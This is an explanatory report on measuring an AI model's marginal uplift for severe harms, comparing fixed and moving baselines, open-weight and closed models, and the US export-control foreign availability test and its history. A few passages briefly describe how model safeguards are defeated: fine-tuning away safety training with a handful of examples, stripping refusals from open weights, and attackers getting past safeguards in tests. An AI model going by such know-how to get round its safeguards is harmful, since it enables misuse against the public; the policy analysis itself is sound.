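# Assessing marginal uplift when a dangerous capability is already widely available

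## What marginal uplift means and what it is measured against

Marginal uplift is how much an AI model increases someone's ability to cause a given harm, compared with what that person could do without it. Developers of the most capable models use the idea to decide how much protection a model needs before release, mainly for severe harms such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A new model may help with a dangerous task, but a model that anyone can download may help nearly as well, and developers have to decide how much that should count in the new model's favour. The question comes up often because downloadable models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), written by an expert group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

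In its simplest form uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the new model − chance of success under the baseline

The baseline is the situation without the new model, including whatever tools, information and other models the same person would use instead. In an invented example, a small group with some laboratory training attempts a harmful task. It succeeds 1% of the time with no AI, 4% with the best downloadable model, and 5% with the new model. The new model's uplift is 4 percentage points against a fixed baseline, set at a date before such models existed, but 1 point against a moving baseline, which includes the most capable models and tools available now. Both figures are correct, but the downloadable model already supplies 3 of the 4 points, and the choice of baseline determines whether the new model's developer is held responsible for them.

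Some researchers use a ratio instead of a difference. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the performance of people working with the model divided by the performance of people working without it, who keep web search and other ordinary tools. The invented case then gives a ratio of 5 on the fixed baseline and 1.25 on the moving one. Ratios make it easier to compare tasks with different scoring. If people can do the task only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. On a moving baseline, only the first model to make the task possible can produce an infinite ratio. But ratios hide the absolute size of a change. A rise from 0.01% to 0.05% and a rise from 1% to 5% both give a ratio of 5, though the first adds four successes in ten thousand attempts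 and the second adds four in a hundred. Subtraction is therefore more informative for estimating harm.

Uplift in this sense concerns a single attempt. Risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats these factors separately. The modellers first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much AI would change each factor, and combine the answers by simulation. Suppose that 100 groups a year made the attempt in the invented case, each with the best help available. The expected number of successes would be one with no AI, four with the downloadable model and five with the new one. Absolute risk is the total from all sources, here five successes a year. Marginal risk is the part that the new model adds to a stated baseline, here four successes a year compared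 with no AI, or one compared with the downloadable model. "Marginal" here means additional, so a marginal risk can be very large.

A new model can add marginal risk even if it provides zero uplift. If it were no better than the downloadable one but 50 more groups tried because it was easier to use, expected successes would rise from four to six.

Marginal risk is often easier to assess than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so people can often compare two situations even when they cannot put a believable probability on either (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). But knowing the difference in risk is not enough to judge whether the total is tolerable. Older safety-critical industries often set a limit on the total. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should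 not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are proxies for risk that don't specify a probability or a quantity of harm.

### The baselines in use

The simplest baseline is a person with no AI, and a similar one is a person with internet search. The test in Amazon's safety framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, is whether a model gives material uplift beyond publicly available research or existing tools, "such as internet search". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties the comparison to a date. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only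 the best AI models of 2023.

Other baselines change as new models are released. An evaluator can compare a model with the same developer's previous one, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It can also compare the model with a competitor's. In its framework, for instance, Microsoft considers uplift over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. These two comparisons can give very different results. If a company that has fallen behind catches up in one release, its new model provides large uplift over its last one but none over its competitor's.

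Companies do not always make clear which baseline they mean. Amazon's "existing tools" might or might not include other companies' models, and in the invented case that determines whether the uplift is 4 points or 1. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper that reviewed developers' safety policies, found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It calls moving baselines "post-AI" and fixed baselines "pre-AI", even when the fixed baseline is 2023-level technology.

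The terms are also used inconsistently. Williams and colleagues use "marginal risk" for a difference from any baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, contrasts "marginal risk assessments" with fixed historical standards in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), so the term covers only moving baselines. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" more narrowly still, for an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Readers therefore need to know which baseline a developer used to understand a claim that a model's marginal risk is low. There is still disagreement about which baseline should govern a release.

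European transport regulation also has a comparative test, known as GAMAB from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. The parallel with AI is limited because new railway signalling normally replaces the old, so total risk stays the same if the two are equally safe. A new AI model is usually used alongside existing models, so it can add to the total risk even if it is as safe as they are.

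### What "available" means for open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but most developers withhold the training data and pipeline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Users can access a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off an account.

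That difference determines which safeguards, meaning measures that limit misuse or theft, can work. The developer of a closed model can combine several. Anthropic lists classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls that exempt trusted users from those classifiers, bounties for outsiders who find ways round the protections, and security controls. Publishing the weights removes most of these. Identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment all require control of the interface between user and model, which the developer no longer has. Only the safeguards built in through training remain, and according to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data lasts better because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned, although a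 user can still supply the missing material at the time of use. A developer can also open a closed model later but cannot recall weights once they are published.

A capability in an open-weight model is fully and permanently available to anyone with the hardware and skill to use it. The largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, and Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But they add that one professional team can strip the safeguards and post the altered version for less skilled users to download.

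A capability in a closed model is available only to the extent that the safeguards fail to block it, and only until the developer withdraws it. But the International AI Safety Report described tests in 2025 in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

This affects the baseline figure used in the subtraction. The 4% in the invented case should be the open-weight model's success rate after a capable user has removed its refusals and tuned it for the task, because a determined attacker could obtain that version. If the comparator is a closed model, the right figure is its success rate with its safeguards running, which may be far below its raw ability. Two models with identical test scores can therefore set quite different baselines. For the same reason, publishing the weights of a model that merely equals a closed rival can add risk,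 because it gives users an ability that the rival's safeguards had partly blocked.

A model can also become available in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then offered broader access through a service, and released the weights last, after the safety evaluations. An assessor using GLM-5.3 as a comparator would have needed a different baseline at each stage.

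### Where the marginal-risk framework came from

Much of the current practice comes from a debate over whether developers should publish model weights at all. In the Stanford policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) wrote that the critical question was how much risk open models add relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies, and judged the evidence of this marginal risk quite limited. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many uses.) About two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The timing was also political, because a White House executive order had just told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models.

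Their complaint was that risk studies left out the comparison. Researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics, but the same information was on the public internet. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, called one such study, from MIT, a cautionary tale. The remedy that Kapoor and colleagues proposed adapts threat modelling from computer security, and has six steps:

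1. Identify the threat: the form of misuse, how an attacker would carry it out, and what resources the attacker has.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal penalties).
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given that existing risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders can respond to the added risk, including with AI of their own.
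6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps form the baseline, which includes existing defenses as well as rival tools. A model that writes persuasive phishing emails may add little if mail filters stop its emails as reliably as they stop human ones. The method allows more than one baseline. An assessor can compare open release with the status quo or with a hypothetical, such as offering the same model only through a service, provided that the assessor examines how well the service's safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.

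When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk of automated discovery of software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for many years, but a fine-tuned open model let people without the skill make them of a specific person. The second case is a warning about availability claims in general, because anyone could buy Photoshop but not everyone had the skill to make these images with it.

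Both verdicts date from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model. The verdict on software vulnerabilities relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers, so it needs to be rechecked before it is applied to later models. As its designers acknowledged, the method does not weigh the benefits of release against the risk, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. A finding of low marginal risk therefore does not settle by itself whether to release a model.

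In 2024, assessments compared open models with a baseline of closed models and web search. Microsoft's 2025 framework includes open-weight models in the baseline, and the model being assessed may well be closed. The marginal uplift argument began as a demand for evidence before anyone restricted open models, but it can now support lighter safeguards on closed ones.

US export control is a useful comparison because officials have long had to decide whether to keep requiring a licence for an item when buyers can get a comparable one abroad, in quantities that make the control ineffective. This is known as the question of foreign availability. Congress and the agencies wrote criteria for answering it and applied them to real goods, so there is a record of how a rule that takes availability into account works in practice.

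## The legal test for foreign availability

The US test for foreign availability is in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. These regulations come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under Part 768, foreign availability exists when the Secretary of Commerce determines that an item of comparable quality is available in fact to a country, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective. The Secretary must then remove the licence requirement (known as decontrol) or approve the licence in question, unless there is a presidential override or a foreign policy reason to refuse.

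### Why Congress adopted the test

If a buyer can get an item elsewhere, an export control denies an adversary nothing and loses an American exporter the sale. The National Academies trace this reasoning to the years after the Second World War, when US officials recognised that controls would fail if only the US applied them to goods that other countries sold freely. In 1949 the US and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee (COCOM) to run a shared embargo. The embargo did not cover firms in countries outside COCOM, or items that the US controlled but its allies did not.

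Congress set out an early version of the test in the *Export Administration Amendments of 1977*. The President could not control an item on national security grounds if it was available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and in quality comparable to the US product, unless there was adequate evidence that lifting the control would harm national security. In that case, the President had to describe the evidence in a report to Congress and take steps towards negotiations with the supplying countries. In the findings of the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, Congress warned that export restrictions could seriously damage the balance of payments and employment, particularly where US restrictions went further than other countries'.

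The *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* replaced "significant" quantities with "sufficient" ones and added that the foreign supply must be enough "to render the controls ineffective in achieving their purposes". The earlier wording could have released an item from control because a large quantity was on sale abroad, even if an adversary needed far more.

Congress also found that acquisitions of sensitive technology had significantly strengthened the Soviet bloc's military industry, and that the US should eliminate foreign availability through negotiation whenever possible. The law therefore treated availability both as a reason to lift a control and as something governments might be able to change. Further amendments in 1988 barred the US from keeping unilateral national security controls except on items with no foreign availability, according to the National Academies' *Finding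 Common Ground* (1991).

### The four criteria

BIS can recommend a positive finding only if the evidence meets all four criteria.

An item is **available in fact** to a country if someone produces it there or the country can obtain it from a third country. An exporter does not have to show that the country already has the item. Sales receipts, shipping documents, advertisements, and displays at trade fairs can all support the claim, as can a statement from a named official at the foreign manufacturer that the company legally can and would sell the item.

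The rule differs by destination. Part 768 lists "controlled countries", including China, Russia and North Korea, and classes all others as non-controlled. An item ordinarily does not count as available to a non-controlled country if that country can get it only under a licence from a government that controls the item in cooperation with the US. In that case another government is already checking the buyers, much as the developer of a closed AI model can check its users. For controlled countries, even supply from a country that took part in multilateral controls could count under the 1979 Act.

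The item must come from a non-US source, defined as a person located outside the jurisdiction of the United States. Proving this can take more work than the definition suggests, because BIS also wants to know how far the item depends on American technology. A submission should state the value of any controlled US parts in the item. Useful evidence includes a list of components and their origins, a foreign patent, or a report that the manufacturer has no financial or administrative link with a US company. The regulation does not explain why BIS wants this information, but it is probably because the US government can restrict a foreign product that relies on American parts by restricting the parts.

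Foreign supply must be available **in sufficient quantity**, meaning enough to defeat the purpose of the control or of refusing a particular licence. For a controlled country, that means enough to cover its military needs, so that US exports would not add significantly to its military potential. Suppose a country's forces need 200 of one type of machine tool and foreign makers can supply 40. Forty might have passed as a "significant" quantity in 1977, but it is not sufficient, because American exporters could still supply the other 160.

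To estimate supply, BIS looks for evidence of serial production, inventories and spare factory capacity, or an analysis of the world market covering five or six years of sales. To estimate need, it can use a knowledgeable source's figure for the country's requirements. It also accepts evidence that foreign countries are not trying to buy the item in the West, presumably because a country that has enough has little reason to buy more.

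In the terms used for AI, the quantity criterion sets a moving baseline, which is what the country can get elsewhere. Officials ask whether American supply would still add much to it. They do not loosen controls in proportion to foreign supply, such as by a fifth when it covers a fifth of the need.

**Of comparable quality.** A foreign item must have the characteristics that BIS's Commerce Control List specifies for the US item. It must also be alike in key characteristics, which include:

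- function
- technological approach
- performance thresholds
- maintainability and service life
- any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control

The last entry ties the comparison to what makes the item dangerous. If officials control a machine because it makes precise parts, a foreign machine that matches its speed and price but not its precision is not comparable.

Maintainability and service life matter because a military buyer needs equipment that keeps working. In 1985 Congress allowed the Secretary to consider cost, reliability, spare parts, maintenance programmes, durability, the quality of the end products and the scale of production. A foreign machine could therefore match the American one's advertised specifications and still fail the test because it could not be repaired. BIS accepts samples, operating manuals, users' records and side-by-side evaluations by independent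 laboratories as evidence, and it can compare the finished goods that each machine produces.

Part 768 also has a looser standard, "similar quality", under which an item need only be substantially alike in key characteristics. This standard applies to a faster licensing route for non-controlled countries, in which a licence takes effect unless BIS refuses the application within a time limit. No items are currently listed as eligible for that route.

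### Requests and deadlines

The 1979 Act required the Secretary to review foreign availability continuously, but outsiders could also start the process. Any party, including an exporter, can file a foreign availability submission. A technical advisory committee, one of the bodies that advise the government on controls in particular technical fields, can file a certification instead.

| Who starts the assessment | Destinations covered | Deadline for the Secretary's determination |
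|---|---|---|
| An exporter or other claimant | Any country | 4 months from the start, with the outcome published within 5 |
| A technical advisory committee | Controlled countries only | 90 days, with a report to Congress |
| The Secretary | Any country | None |

BIS announces each assessment in the Federal Register. It also notifies the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence community, which must provide any relevant information and can review the drafts. These agencies advise Commerce, which makes the determination. Under the 1979 Act, the Secretary of Commerce did not need any other department's approval. A claimant can appeal a negative determination.

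The regulation's deadlines are weaker than the statute's were. Under the Act, the Secretary had four months from receiving an exporter's claim. Under Part 768, the four months run from the start of the assessment, and BIS starts one only when it decides it has enough evidence to believe that foreign availability may exist. This gives the agency some control over when the period begins. Part 768 also omits the Act's penalty for delay, under which Commerce could no longer require a licence for the item if it did not send its result for publication within a month of the determination.

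### What counts as evidence

Much of the evidence that exporters can use is ordinary commercial material. The 1985 law listed foreign manufacturers' catalogues, brochures and manuals, articles from reputable trade publications, photographs, and depositions based on eyewitness accounts. An eyewitness might report seeing the machine operating in the country concerned, ideally giving its make, model and performance. BIS adds evidence it gathers itself, including intelligence, technical analysis and an assessment of the country's military needs. It warns that it usually needs several types of evidence for each criterion.

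The 1985 law also required the Secretary to accept an applicant's written claims if "reasonable" evidence supported them, unless "reliable" evidence contradicted them. Part 768 defines both kinds of evidence as relevant, credible information, but reliable evidence must also be dependable. The law's examples of reliable evidence were scientific or physical examination, expert opinion based on adequate facts, and intelligence.

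The one-word difference placed the burden on officials who wanted to keep the control, because they had to produce better evidence than the exporter. An exporter with a credible catalogue and a few trade articles would win if the government had only doubts, or information that was credible but not reliable. The rule suited a law that Congress had written partly to protect exporters, but it also meant that a finding of availability could rest on a manufacturer's untested claims about its product.

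Part 768 keeps both definitions but not the duty to accept the exporter's account. BIS considers whether the reasonable and reliable evidence on each criterion is enough to recommend a finding either way.

### One shipment or the whole control

An exporter can request two kinds of assessment. In a denied-licence assessment, the exporter seeks permission for a particular sale that BIS has refused, or has said it intends to refuse, on national security grounds. The exporter must file within 90 days of the denial, and the evidence must concern that export and the foreign item said to be comparable. A positive finding applies only to the items, countries and quantities in the application. In a decontrol assessment, the claimant asks BIS to remove the licence requirement altogether for one or more countries, and can file at any time.

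The quantity in one application can be very different from the quantity the country needs. In the invented case above, an exporter applies to sell ten machine tools to the country that needs 200. Foreign makers can supply 40, so the buyer could find ten elsewhere, and refusing the licence seems pointless. The same reasoning would apply to every later application for ten. Twenty approvals would defeat the control by giving the country all 200 machines, when foreign makers could have supplied only 40.

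Under Part 768, the denied-licence procedure is not meant to remove a control "by incrementally providing a country with amounts" that together make up a sufficient quantity. The Secretary will not approve a licence on availability grounds if the approval would itself make the control ineffective. However, the rule gives no method for adding up earlier approvals, and its operative sentence concerns the effect of a single licence. The rule therefore protects the control only if officials keep a running total of approvals and judge each new application against that total.

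After a positive finding on one licence, the Secretary must also consider whether a full decontrol assessment is warranted. If that assessment succeeds, BIS must also remove national security controls on similar items whose technical parameters do not exceed those of the decontrolled item. Requiring a licence for a slower machine would achieve little if exporters could ship a faster one without a licence.

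BIS may review an earlier finding and recommend a change in the control if it learns that a foreign source is no longer available or that a new one has appeared. It has no fixed schedule for these reviews, so a finding can stay in place after the facts have changed unless somebody brings new evidence.

### The national security override

Even after the Secretary has found foreign availability, the President can keep a control, but only by deciding that removing the control would be detrimental to national security. Exporters cannot appeal that decision. If an exporter or the Secretary started the case, BIS must publish the Secretary's finding, the President's decision, a concise statement of the reasons and an estimate of the economic impact.

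After an override, the President must also actively pursue negotiations with the governments of the source countries to eliminate the foreign supply. The 1977 law had required only steps towards negotiations, with no consequence if they failed. In 1985 Congress added a time limit. If the foreign availability remained six months after the President's decision, Commerce could no longer require a licence. The President could extend the period by 12 months, but only by certifying to Congress that the talks were progressing and that losing the control would harm national security. If the foreign availability continued, the control could therefore last at most 18 months after an override.

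Part 768 repeats these limits. When negotiations end, BIS keeps the control only to the extent that they have eliminated the foreign source. If a country agrees to cut off the supply, BIS in return drops the licence requirement for exports of the item to that country.

The 1979 Act also covered future supply. If the President had reason to believe that a controlled item might become available from another country, and that talks could prevent it, the President had to start them promptly. Expected availability was not enough for decontrol, which required an item that the buyer could actually get.

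### Where the test does not apply

Part 768 covers only items that the US controls for national security. A finding of foreign availability does not settle whether a foreign policy control on the same item should stay, and BIS can still refuse a licence on foreign policy grounds. An administration that wants to keep controlling a widely available item can therefore avoid Part 768 if it has a foreign policy reason for the control. Under the 1985 law, availability from other countries was one of several factors the President had to consider in determining that a foreign policy control was likely to achieve its purpose.

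Certain encryption items are also outside the test. In 1996 President Clinton moved some encryption products from the US Munitions List, which covers military items, to the Commerce Department's list. He exempted them from the foreign availability rules, whether or not comparable products were on sale abroad. In the order, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, he explained that public disclosure or judicial review of the products' foreign availability could reveal classified information and harm US interests.

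The 1985 law contained another exception, for buyers who had broken the rules. If reliable evidence showed that someone had diverted controlled goods to an unauthorised use, the Secretary had to deny those responsible further exports of controlled goods for as long as the diversion continued, even if they could buy the same goods elsewhere.

### The test's legal standing since 2018

The 1979 Act expired in August 2001, but successive presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers, through an executive order and annual notices. The 1985 law had required Commerce to set up an Office of Foreign Availability. By 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security had assigned foreign availability assessments to a new Office of Technology Evaluation, which also investigated the effect of imports on national security.

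Congress replaced the old statute with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The new law repealed most of the 1979 Act, including the sections behind the foreign availability test, but not the regulations. Part 768 survives under a transition clause in the U.S. Code that keeps existing rules in effect until officials modify, supersede, set aside or revoke them. The section on *Procedures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, was still in force in June 2026.

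The text is out of date. It still cites the repealed Act as its authority, and its list of controlled countries includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been in NATO since 2004. Before BIS can decontrol an item for a controlled country, the State Department is supposed to submit the proposal to "the former COCOM regime", whose members disbanded it in 1994.

The 2018 Act also has a foreign availability provision, but it is much more limited. As codified in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), it requires the Secretary to establish a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities to make a US control or licence denial ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", but Congress did not specify the mechanism. Decontrol would satisfy the wording, and negotiations with the supplier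 might too. The provision has no deadline, no duty to accept an exporter's evidence and no 18-month limit on keeping an ineffective control.

Other parts of the Act keep the old reasoning as general policy. The U.S. Code now states that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective, and that the US should use them only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. Officials who identify emerging technologies for control must consider how those technologies are developing abroad. These provisions require officials to consider foreign availability, whereas the 1979 Act required them to drop a control once they found that the item was available abroad, unless the President intervened.

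The detailed test therefore still exists, but it is now easier to change. Part 768 requires decontrol after a positive finding, and an exporter can still file a submission. However, this obligation now comes from a regulation that Commerce can amend, rather than from a statute that only Congress could change.

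## What happened when the test was applied

The Commerce Department started a foreign availability programme in 1983. By July 1987 its formal assessments had led to the release of two items from control, and most cases had taken far longer than the intended 90 days. The fullest account of those years comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress.

Before the programme, the 1977 law required officials to consider foreign availability, but according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1979), nobody was responsible for setting a standard for what counted as comparable. Government experts disagreed about the same information. In one case a technical group found an item widely available, including in the Soviet Union, but some Defense Department members wanted to keep the control because the communist-made versions were less accurate. Company representatives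 sometimes reported, from catalogues at trade fairs, that communist countries were making a controlled item, but when the intelligence agencies checked, they could find nobody who had seen one. Congress still listed manufacturers' catalogues as acceptable evidence in 1985.

### The first 35 assessments

By July 1987 Commerce had started 35 formal assessments and finished nine, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988).

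| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Decontrolled because of foreign availability | Automatic wafer saws; a type of infrared laser detector |
| No licence needed under the existing rules | Floppy disks; two types of spectrometer |
| No foreign availability, so licence still needed | Mask alignment systems for chipmaking; Winchester disk drives; aerial film; digital office switching systems |

The nine cases took 16 months on average, and the quickest took six. Of the 26 unfinished cases, one had been open for almost four years. The 90-day limit was legally binding only when a technical advisory committee had certified foreign availability, but Commerce had adopted the same limit for exporters' claims. The Defense Department called the limit unrealistic.

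Commerce disputed the count, saying it had completed 24 decontrol assessments by October 1987. It treated a case as complete once the Office of Foreign Availability had submitted it for a decision, while GAO counted a case only when Commerce published the result. GAO's measure is more useful to exporters, who gained nothing from an unpublished finding.

These figures also come from a young programme. In May 1987 the office had 19 of its 26 authorised staff, and earlier it had far fewer. In the last four months of 1987, Commerce decontrolled some ship propellers and published positive findings on three other products.

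Commerce also did quicker in-house reviews, mainly for the annual revision of the control list. GAO's Mendelowitz told a House subcommittee in *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) that Commerce had finished 33 of these reviews since August 1983, taking about three months for each. Commerce found foreign availability in 21 of them. In eight of the other 12, it could not tell whether there was foreign availability, which had the same effect as finding none.

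A review estimated how likely foreign availability was. It did not have to meet the legal requirements of an assessment, and it did not oblige anyone to lift a control. Comparing the two success rates, 21 of 33 and two of nine, therefore shows little about how much the formal process held back, especially as the items were different. Even a positive review could take a long time to change anything. Of the 18 reviews prepared for the list revision on items already under control, eight were positive. By February 1987, two of those had led to decontrol and the other six were waiting for a decision in COCOM, the allies' embargo committee.

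### The wafer saws

Chipmakers use automatic wafer saws to cut a finished silicon wafer into separate chips. The Commerce Department began to study the saws' foreign availability in September 1984 and reached a preliminary positive finding nine months later. It sent the draft to the Defense Department on 14 June 1985. Defense replied on 28 January 1986 and disagreed.

Commerce took almost six more months to publish its finding, on 8 July 1986. Six days later it announced that exporters no longer needed a licence to sell the saws within the non-communist world. Sales to the Soviet bloc had to wait because the administration wanted its COCOM partners to agree first. Commerce and Defense then spent two months agreeing on the cables instructing the US delegation to raise the matter. The allies consented, and on 18 March 1987 Commerce announced full decontrol.

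The whole process took 30 months. Research took nine months, and more than a year passed between the first draft and publication. GAO's 16-month average only covers the time up to publication, so it leaves out the final stage, which took eight months here. GAO nevertheless supported seeking the allies' consent. If the US had released the saws without that consent, it would have weakened the agreement that kept other countries from selling controlled goods.

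### Why the cases took so long

Gathering the evidence and drafting the assessment took a median of seven months, and as long as 28. The best evidence would have been the foreign manufacturer's component costs and actual sales, and the Soviet bloc's military requirements. GAO observed that the manufacturer and the Soviet buyer were the most likely to have this information, and that neither was likely to share it with the US government. Commerce had to ask companies, embassies and intelligence agencies instead, and often waited weeks or months for an answer.

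Disagreement with Defense was the other main cause of delay. Defense usually sent its first reply within a month or two, although some replies took more than six months. The longer delays often came after Defense objected. In July 1987, ten cases were waiting for Commerce to act on a Defense reply, one of them for more than three years. Commerce's draft finding had been positive in all ten.

Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings that a technology was available and had never opposed a finding that one was not. Defense's job was to keep useful technology from the Soviet military, so this pattern is not surprising, and it does not show that the objections were wrong. But it left only the exporter, who did not have access to the classified evidence, to challenge a mistaken finding that a technology was unavailable.

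Commerce had to consult Defense but did not need its consent. GAO concluded that Commerce was reluctant to act without it. Commerce denied this, saying that national security required full consideration of Defense's arguments. GAO pointed to the delays and to Commerce's request that Congress state explicitly that the Secretary did not need other agencies' approval.

Commerce and Defense could not agree on how to share files. Commerce refused to photocopy whole case files for Defense but offered to let Defense staff come and read them. Defense said it lacked the people to do so. The Energy Department accepted a similar offer and sent staff to copy an entire safe full of material about foreign computers. Commerce complained that Defense had never volunteered information and had refused specific requests. Defense replied that it had received few, if any, written requests.

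Defense asked the President to use the national security override in four cases. By June 1987 President Reagan had declined to use it for three products: jig grinders (precision machine tools), wire bonders (which attach the fine wires inside chip packages) and 16-bit microcomputers. Defense objected again, with new information that it said disproved the availability of the wire bonders. Commerce published its finding of availability in September and lifted the licence requirement for certain wire bonders within the non-communist world just before Christmas, almost six months after the President's decision.

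Congress was already considering firmer deadlines. A House bill would have given Commerce 180 days to answer a licence applicant's claim, and a Senate bill 120, after which the exporter would no longer need a licence. Defense warned that this could release a strategic product before anyone had analysed it properly. The Act later set a four-month limit, which matches the Senate's figure.

### What officials accepted as proof

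GAO examined Commerce's evidence in seven cases and found a mix of product brochures, trade publications, users' accounts and industry studies. It judged that this was probably the best evidence Commerce could realistically get, but Commerce sometimes filled gaps with assumptions.

To show that a product did not come from the US, Commerce searched its licensing records, asked American manufacturers and relied on its analysts' general knowledge. If it found no clear sign of controlled American parts, it treated the criterion as met. Exporters could not have learned from the regulations that a lack of evidence was enough.

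Defense concentrated on quality and quantity. It complained that Commerce treated two products as comparable if they did the same job, without comparing their measured performance. The objection was serious because a control often exists to deny a particular level of precision or speed. For example, two machine tools can both grind holes while only one is accurate enough for a missile part.

Commerce sometimes argued that the Soviet military had, or could get, enough of an item because the civilian economy produced or used it on a large scale. Defense said Commerce had not supplied the numbers to support this. Commerce conceded that the sufficiency criterion was hard to interpret, but said it had access to classified and unclassified reports on Soviet military needs.

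Defense's own evidence was not clearly better than the other side's. In two disputed cases, GAO called it generally inconclusive because it consisted mainly of what Defense's engineers and technical consultants knew. Defense rejected this description and stressed their expertise, but outsiders could not easily check their judgement. The other side in those cases relied heavily on documents that might overstate a product's performance.

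### Why so few exporters filed

By February 1987, exporters had filed only three claims and technical advisory committees had filed five. Mendelowitz suggested that companies saw little sign that a claim would succeed, did not know how much proof they would have to pay for, and feared disclosing commercial secrets.

Exporters also had less to gain from the programme than the law's supporters might have expected. Of about 115,000 export licence applications in the 1986 fiscal year, fewer than 4,000 were for the Soviet bloc and more than 102,000 were for the non-communist world. Most exporters wanted faster licences for sales to friendly countries, but the programme concentrated on what communist countries could get.

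Companies filed seven more claims between March and July 1987, once the programme had begun to produce results and around the time of the first decontrols. Company officials told GAO that industry would not use the process actively unless it led to positive findings. The early shortage of claims is therefore weak evidence that few controlled items were available abroad.

### Personal computers in 1989

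In July 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher issued a finding that mid-range personal computers were already available to the Soviet bloc. According to Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*, he cited 70 vendors in 11 countries outside COCOM and said factories in Czechoslovakia and Hungary were already assembling some desktop machines.

The Defense Department had opposed the change throughout an 18-month review. Officials explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989) that a formal policy change would have needed the department's approval, but a foreign availability finding did not. Two years after GAO had described the Commerce Department as reluctant to act alone, Commerce used the finding to bypass the Defense Department.

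Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly objected that the sales would give the bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". That could be true even in a market with 70 vendors. Current and former Pentagon officials argued that large networks of these computers would improve Soviet research, logistics and communications. If so, the effect of the sales depended on how many good machines the bloc could buy without American suppliers. The number of vendors is a poor measure of that, since 70 small assemblers might supply fewer machines than one large American company.

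President George H. W. Bush supported Mosbacher, and the new rule took effect on 15 August. The US had been the only one of COCOM's 17 members to object to these sales, so the allies were almost certain to approve.

### High-performance computers in the 1990s

Disputes over computers recurred because their speed rose so quickly. Regulators measured it in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Early in the Clinton administration, the Office of Foreign Availability announced that it would raise the export licence threshold from 12.5 to 67 MTOPS, Tech Monitor reported. The American Electronics Association had asked for 210, arguing that companies in Taiwan, India and South Korea could build such machines and were taking sales from American companies.

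The administration went much further in January 1996. It let exporters sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more to military buyers in those countries, or to buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction. The law did not require a foreign availability assessment for this decision. The administration relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which had concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available and impossible to control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997.

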